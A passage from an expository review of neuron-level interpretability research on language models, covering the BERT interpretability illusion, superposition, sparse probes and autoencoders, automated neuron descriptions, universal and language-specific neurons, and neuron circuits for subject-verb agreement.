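In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the base version of BERT. The sentences came from the question website Quora, a set of Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's vector at the marker that opens every input. They treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron, so these neurons are coordinates of the residual stream.

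On the Quora sentences, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and given the neuron a wrong or, at best, partial label.

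To find out how common this was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all the coordinates), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading. Two people judged each set. The table gives the results as percentages.

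| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 48 | 38 |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The sample is small, with only five to eight neuron sets from each dataset. Still, the second row shows that random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did, so a readable pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. The privileged-basis argument predicts this result for the residual stream.

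Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could use BERT's vectors to distinguish the four datasets with high accuracy, so the top sentences from each come from different regions of the space. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to be near neighbours and share a topic, even if that topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. Third, people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6.

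They also found some meanings that held across datasets. They divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend in a single dataset. Between 23 and 30 per cent did in each dataset, and 1.9 per cent did in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. The words that showed the trend most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

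They advised testing every label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that consistently raise the probability of one particular next token may avoid the illusion. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

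### Superposition in a toy model

Dataset choice explains why a researcher might miss some of a neuron's meanings, but not why a neuron would have several. Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes errors only when overlapping features are active together, which seldom happens because most features are rare, as with a feature for Martin Luther King, whom few tokens refer to.

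They demonstrated this in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i, and b is a bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over features and examples:

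L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The product Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures how much an active feature j leaks into the output for feature i. This leak is called interference. In a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first term, and overlap between directions raises the second. For this linear network, representing more features than dimensions never pays. With the ReLU it can, because any negative interference becomes zero, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

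Suppose there are five equally important features and h has only two numbers. The network can space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have one of −0.81. The table shows the network's five outputs, with no bias, when each active feature has the value 1.

| Output | Only feature 1 active | Features 1 and 2 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
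|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | 0 (was −0.81) | 0 (was −0.50) | 0.19 |
| Feature 4 | 0 (was −0.81) | 0 (was −1.62) | 0 (was −0.50) |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | 0 (was −0.50) | 0 (was −0.50) |
| (squared error) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.69 |

The pentagon's error is small when only one feature is active. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the other three would instead produce errors of 0 and 1 respectively, or 0.6 on average. When features 1 and 3 are both active, however, the pentagon's largest output is for feature 2, which is absent. No later layer could correct this, because h is exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce at a strength of 0.62.

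Sparsity determines how often such collisions happen. With five features, each active half the time, two or more are active together in 81 per cent of examples. If each is active a tenth of the time, the figure is 8 per cent. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

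The first coordinate of h in the example is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. If that coordinate were a neuron, it would be polysemantic. The analogy is imperfect because no nonlinearity acts on h, so its axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks that computed absolute values in superposition, but they write that it is "very unclear" which of these results generalise to real networks.

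### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier two-neuron example, there were only two features, yet each rotated unit mixed both.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic report that they tried to prevent superposition by training models with very few active neurons, in the extreme case one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They give an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, only one of which occurs at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron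 is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that this can happen even when a network has enough room to give every feature its own neuron.

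A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that a model uses superposition. Even if superposition was a misdiagnosis, as some researchers argued in 2026, polysemantic neurons would still need an explanation.

### Dedicated neurons and shared ones

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of neuron in real language models. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron may be enough. If accuracy rises with k, the information is probably spread across several neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Here a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer, so the basis is privileged.

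For small k, their algorithm provably finds the best set of neurons, which partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's complaint that a probe can perform well even when the neurons are ranked badly. But the proof covers only the neurons that pass an initial filter. That filter compares averages, as the Probeless ranking does, so it would discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

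The clearest case of sharing came from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. When Gurnee and colleagues compared each compound only with other phrases containing one of its words, many single neurons seemed to detect it almost perfectly. On a much larger sample of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in one layer that were each active on the phrase and on much else. Little else activated all three, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other text in the sample.

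A neuron's top examples can be badly misleading. One neuron in the smallest model responded to many phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when the researchers ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Other neurons did seem dedicated to a single feature, mostly in the middle layers. One was active on French text, and another on the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues set such neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8 per cent. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2 per cent. The loss on other kinds of text was nearly unaffected.

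The researchers are careful about calling these neurons monosemantic, meaning that each has exactly one meaning. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many code neurons were inactive in comments. Another neuron seemed to detect paper titles, with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. Most tokens are not titles, so the test data contained too few of the exceptions to affect the score. The other activations were on section headings, so the neuron is still easy to interpret, but the case shows how easily a rare second meaning could go unnoticed.

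A feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition either. A model could recognise a living female footballer by combining one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a clear meaning. A probe would need all three neurons, just as it needed several for "social security". Only the neurons' behaviour on other text can distinguish this case from superposition.

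Larger models tended to represent programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Some features may also split as models grow. For example, a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one general neuron for capital letters.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

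A sparse probe can only look for features that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Bricken and colleagues wanted to recover features without a list, so they trained a sparse autoencoder. Given a layer's activations a, it computes a longer list of feature values f and then rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + bₑ)

a ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b and bₑ are biases. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the feature values. The second penalty is an L1 penalty, so it pushes most features to zero on any given token.

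In the pentagon example, the autoencoder would receive the two numbers in h and return five. It could take the dot product of h with each of the five directions, multiply by 1.45 and subtract 0.45. When only feature 1 is active at full strength, this gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it gives a small value for feature 2 and 0 for the others, including features 1 and 3. The method therefore depends on features being as rare as the superposition hypothesis assumes.

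Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of a transformer with one block and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The main autoencoder learned 4,096 features from 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. The researchers left 460 of these out of their analyses because they were never or almost never active. Some of the others responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, which represents computer data as letters and digits. The neuron most similar to the Hebrew feature had a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and no neuron had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly.

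One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activations, because earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples. The rater scored how well an explanation fitted the activations, how specific it was, and whether it matched the tokens that the unit made more likely. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even suggest what it represented.

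The difference is large, but it comes from a single rater who had worked on the method and from only 162 features and neurons in total. An automated test supported this result. Claude described each unit and then had to say which tokens the unit promoted. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that autoencoder features in larger models are much easier to interpret than neurons, even when only the most active neurons are counted.

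Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations, a kind of control that most neuron rankings lacked. This autoencoder learned many features for single tokens, such as "file", but the researchers could not interpret the rest. Features for single tokens are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, but the original model's richer features do depend on training.

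The features do not capture the whole layer. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the layer's benefit. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5 per cent, but it used 256 features for every neuron. The median neuron score of 0 may be unusually low because the model has only one block and so lacks the middle layers where Gurnee and colleagues found most of their dedicated neurons in deeper models.

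### Describing every neuron automatically

Other researchers continued to study individual neurons and tried to automate the labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

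GPT-4's descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. In its post about the work, OpenAI acknowledges that "the vast majority" of the descriptions score poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. It suggests that some neurons may have many meanings, or a single meaning that people have no word for.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons that had scored 0.8 or higher. They generated sentences that matched each neuron's description and collected text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted its description, and the description covered 50 per cent of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

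These neurons had passed the original test because of how Bills and colleagues chose the passages. Each score used five passages with very high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the mistake. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had almost no relation to accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

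Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. In one task, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set selected neurons to the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words changed it much more often, so the layer contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions had missed them.

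Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects. Their tests don't support such a general conclusion, because they covered only a few broad concepts, such as numbers and verbs, which a model probably handles with many neurons. Later work on entity neurons found strong effects from single neurons.

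The research organisation Transluce made the descriptions better and cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. Llama's gated MLP neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so they described each neuron separately for each sign. One neuron had strongly positive activations on "east" in phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest.

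Choi and colleagues improved on earlier work mainly by generating many candidate descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and only the highest-scoring one mentioned that the neuron responded to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". The final descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. That comparison favours the automated method, which chose each description from 25 candidates using the same kind of score. The score also has much the same weakness as before, because it uses 20 of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and only five random ones. Choi and colleagues mention cases where a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on lower activations, which the descriptions may not cover.

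### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can't be accurate for a neuron with several meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues therefore took 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, they generated ten texts that matched it and measured how often these activated the neuron more than random texts did, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance.

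| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One description per neuron, earlier methods | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, since the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. The average PRISM description was no better than the older ones. For Llama it scored close to chance, so many of the five descriptions do not fit their neuron. PRISM also always returns five clusters, whether or not the neuron has five meanings, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions are to tell whether the meanings are distinct. By this measure, a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic responds to several concepts, including quantities and indefinite articles, though those two are arguably related because "a" and "one" often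 serve the same function.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings per neuron vary. One language model proposes a broad description, another breaks it into separate conditions, and a clustering step merges the duplicates. A further model then revises each description several times based on its score, which raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The method found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These averages depend on how finely the second model divides a description, and they cover only text that strongly activates the neuron, so they are more useful for comparing models than for counting meanings.

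### Neurons that respond to a word rather than a meaning

Counting a neuron's meanings is also difficult because words can have several. If a neuron is active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers, a standard measure counts two unrelated concepts, but the neuron may simply be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities by comparing pairs of sentences whose target words had the same or different forms and the same or different meanings. They used 407 words with several meanings and nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

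For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the target words. Similarity was highest when form and meaning both matched and lowest when neither did. The informative pairs were those in between. In every model, two uses of "bank" with different meanings had more similar activations than two synonyms did. The researchers express the difference as a share of the whole range:

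R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both the same − both different)

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the top two values were 0.117 and 0.076, and R was 0.45. In GPT-2, R fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, as one would expect if later layers determine which meaning applies.

Autoencoders do not remove the problem. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on these words did not distinguish their meanings, and quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder made almost no difference. One feature, automatically labelled as relating to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words and was active on nearly half of all inputs.

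Ait Hou and Hwa also ran mean ablations on neurons in GPT-2. Ablating neurons that respond to one meaning of a word mostly made the model worse at predicting sentences with that meaning. Ablating neurons that don't distinguish between the word's meanings had little effect on predicting sentences with either meaning. Measures of polysemanticity that count shared neurons should therefore control for word form.

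When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They call this a conservative lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to each word. Still, a shared word cannot explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and web requests, or to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

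### Labels and ablations from the earlier studies

The claim that one neuron has one meaning is the weakest, particularly when it is based on the examples that activate the neuron most. Kádár and colleagues' unit for moving vehicles and Dalvi and colleagues' neuron for months may well respond to other things at lower activations or in other kinds of text. The sentiment neuron's label is better supported because it is based on whole sets of reviews, but it may not fit other kinds of text.

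The measured effect of removing a neuron holds whatever else the neuron responds to. For example, removing unit 776 made Lakretz and colleagues' model worse at agreement with plural subjects. Calling it "the plural unit" is a stronger claim, because their tests covered only agreement. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing such a label with their French neuron, since they measured how much removing it hurt the model's performance on other kinds of text as well as on French.

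## Neuron families and neuron circuits in large language models, 2024 to 2026

While some researchers trained autoencoders to replace neurons, others kept ranking and ablating neurons in models with up to tens of billions of parameters. They first sorted neurons into types, such as detectors of a single word or a single language. By 2026, they were looking for small groups of neurons that carry out a computation together. In all this work, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer.

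### Dead neurons, word detectors and position neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons were active in OPT, a family of transformers from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is zero or positive. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues note that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

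Many other neurons in the first half detected particular words. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it was active at least 95 per cent of the time when those tokens appeared. This tests both whether the neuron responds almost only to those tokens and whether it responds to them consistently, which a list of top examples cannot do. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, usually for variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". More than 80 per cent of them also pushed the residual stream away from the tokens they detected. The "weather" neuron, for example, promoted "patterns" and "conditions" and suppressed "weather". This makes sense because the model has to turn the current word into a prediction of the next one.

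Other neurons depended on a word's position in the text, as some had in the translation models of Bau and colleagues. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active in certain ranges of positions, and all ten were needed to cover every position. Larger models had more dead neurons and token detectors but fewer neurons that marked exact positions. The 350-million-parameter model, which applies normalisation after each component instead of before, had no dead neurons, so a small change in architecture may change what kinds of neuron a model has. All these results are counts of neuron activity, without ablations.

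### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

Bau and colleagues had ranked translation neurons by how closely they matched neurons in other models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this idea to five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, using 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the neurons of each layer in the other models, and computed

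excess correlation = average of (best match among neurons − best match among rotated units)

with the average running over the other four models. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 before the rotation and 0.2 after it, its excess correlation is 0.6. The rotation is the control that most earlier neuron rankings lacked.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the cut-off for calling a neuron universal. In the small version, 4.16 per cent did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off has no principled basis. The low percentages fit the earlier finding by Brown and colleagues that separately trained networks do not learn the same axes.

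The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. The most common type responded to a single word or word fragment, and others responded to the previous token, the token's position, a grammatical property or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that was most active on the letter itself and less active on words beginning with it.

Some neurons in the later layers were easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Some raised the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and others lowered it. The neurons that lowered it were more active when the next token did belong to the set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with opposite effects together give a better-calibrated estimate of its probability.

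One neuron in GPT-2's last layer had very large weights but hardly changed the relative scores of the possible next words. It adds a large vector to the model's final vector, in a direction that has little direct effect on the scores. This raises the final vector's standard deviation, and because GPT-2 divides by that standard deviation before computing the scores, all the scores shrink together. For example, if only two words are possible and their scores are 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers that to 0.73. When the researchers fixed the neuron at higher values, the predictions became much less certain, while the rank of the correct word barely changed. They caution that the model may not use the neuron this way on ordinary text, because in some cases a higher activation made the predictions more certain.

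Many universal neurons seemed to have duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text, but very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the duplicates respond differently to rarer inputs, or that each makes different errors and the model benefits from combining them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up that also used five GPT-2 models, reports that over 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at the next stage of training, and that ablating them made the models significantly worse at predicting text.

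### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that large models use for one language more than for others. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and measured how often every neuron was active. They then divided each neuron's frequencies by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

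entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the languages, and p is each language's share of the neuron's activity. Low entropy means one or two languages account for most of that activity. The table gives the entropy in bits for four invented neurons.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.19 |
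| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

Neuron B is almost never active, but it has the same entropy as A because dividing by the sum removes the difference in scale. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language (51.5 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model). They kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by two languages still counts as specific to both. Neuron C is an example, and its entropy is even lower than that of A, which strongly favours one language.

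Tang and colleagues tested the neurons by zeroing one language's set at a time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and having the model answer questions in six languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column averages each language's scores from the five runs in which another language's neurons were zeroed.

| Language of the question | Intact model | Random neurons removed | Own neurons removed | Another language's neurons removed |
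|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered its score the most in every case, and removing random neurons had very little effect. But the neurons are not entirely specific to one language, since removing another language's neurons also lowered the scores. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French (2.57) almost as much as removing the French ones did.

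Changing the neurons' activations could also change which language the model used. Llama 2 often answered in the wrong language, and raising a language's neurons to their average activation for that language largely fixed this. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 per cent. Most of the roughly 23,000 language-specific neurons were near the input or the output. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

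Later studies raise doubts about the method and the label. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the score to programming languages and describes it as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". The neurons may also track writing systems more than languages, as the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests. Two findings from the original study are consistent with this. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, and those languages share many characters. When Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in Traditional Chinese characters mixed with English, so it could still produce some Chinese, but in a different script.

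### Testing a circuit for subject-verb agreement

Research on circuits tries to explain how a model does something, such as write French, which a list of neurons for French does not do. It starts from a specific behaviour and looks for a small set of components that can produce it. By 2025, most researchers who wanted finer detail than whole attention heads or layers built their circuits from autoencoder features, because they believed neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits built from neurons really were larger than those built from features, using Llama 3.1 8B and the kind of agreement task that had revealed the number units in the LSTM.

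They used four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They chose the circuit using 300 pairs per template and tested it on 40 other pairs. The measure, m, was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They counted the same neuron at two tokens as two members of the circuit.

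To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and measured m again. They also did the reverse, replacing only the neurons inside the circuit. Two ratios summarise the results:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

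"With nothing" means every neuron is set to its average value. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 1 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.7, its faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.3, the completeness is 0.3/3, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Completeness guards against duplication, which affected earlier rankings. If two sets of neurons each contain all the information about number, a circuit made of one set can be perfectly faithful. But removing that circuit leaves the other set in place, so m stays high and the completeness score shows that the circuit is missing something.

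### Why hidden units give smaller circuits

Arora and colleagues found that, at the same faithfulness and completeness, circuits built from the hidden units before W₂ were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs after W₂, which earlier studies had used as their baseline. The difference was similar in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The equation for the layer suggests why. Suppose a single hidden neuron marks the subject as plural, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The layer then adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the residual stream. Keeping this signal takes one member in a circuit of hidden units but four in a circuit of output coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 output coordinates, and a neuron's output vector can involve nearly all of them.

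Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the hidden units have a privileged basis and the outputs after W₂ do not. They also found that importance was spread more unevenly over the hidden units, with more extreme scores, so a few top-ranked units accounted for more of the total effect. Earlier researchers may have been right about their own baseline, but the comparison shows that it was a poor test of neurons.

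### How RelP scores neurons

Choosing hidden units narrowed the gap with autoencoder features, but Arora and colleagues also had to change how they ranked neurons to close it. They replaced integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, with RelP. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the paired sentences by a slope, the amount m rises per unit of activation. An ordinary slope can be misleading. Llama's MLP layers use a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, the output is −0.28, but this is the lowest point of the curve, so the slope is zero. Multiplying the input by the slope would therefore attribute none of the output to the input.

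RelP avoids this by treating some parts of the calculation as constants when it computes the slope. For SiLU, it keeps σ(x) at its value for the current sentence, 0.22, which becomes the slope. Multiplying this slope by −1.28 gives −0.28, the actual output. RelP also treats attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants. The model's predictions stay the same because RelP changes only how slopes are calculated.

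The gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two projections of the same input. Suppose these are 2x and 3x. At x = 1, their product, 6x², is 6, but its slope is 12. The input times the slope would therefore be twice the output, and the excess would double again at each further MLP layer. RelP halves the slope at each such multiplication so that the scores add up to the quantity they are meant to explain.

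Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the original model. On a separate benchmark for finding important attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, RelP did about as well on average as the best existing method. Its advantage over integrated gradients is therefore clearest for individual neurons.

### Two hundred neurons and what they do

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, although Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token. The circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features, so using autoencoders did not make them sparser on this task. Neurons also have the advantage of belonging to the original model, whereas a feature circuit may need an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

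This is strong evidence against the general claim that neurons cannot form sparse circuits, but it comes from one grammatical behaviour in four simple templates. The test also left attention running, so the 200 neurons do not explain how number information gets from the subject to the verb.

To see what the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit respond to, Arora and colleagues looked up the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated automatically. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and concerned whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in the final layers and concerned the form of the verb. The descriptions were often poor. One neuron's label mentions the Portuguese word "podem", but Arora and colleagues judged from its examples that its negative activations mark plural subjects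 in English.

They then applied the method to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the version of Llama trained for chat. The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Weakening or strengthening any group except "state" changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

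The researchers chose these 23 neurons by hand and chose a separate strength for each intervention, so the diagram partly reflects their choices. A test of one neuron across all 50 questions is more convincing. Changing only the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed a model's behaviour, and this result is a clear counterexample.

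### Finding groups without choosing a task

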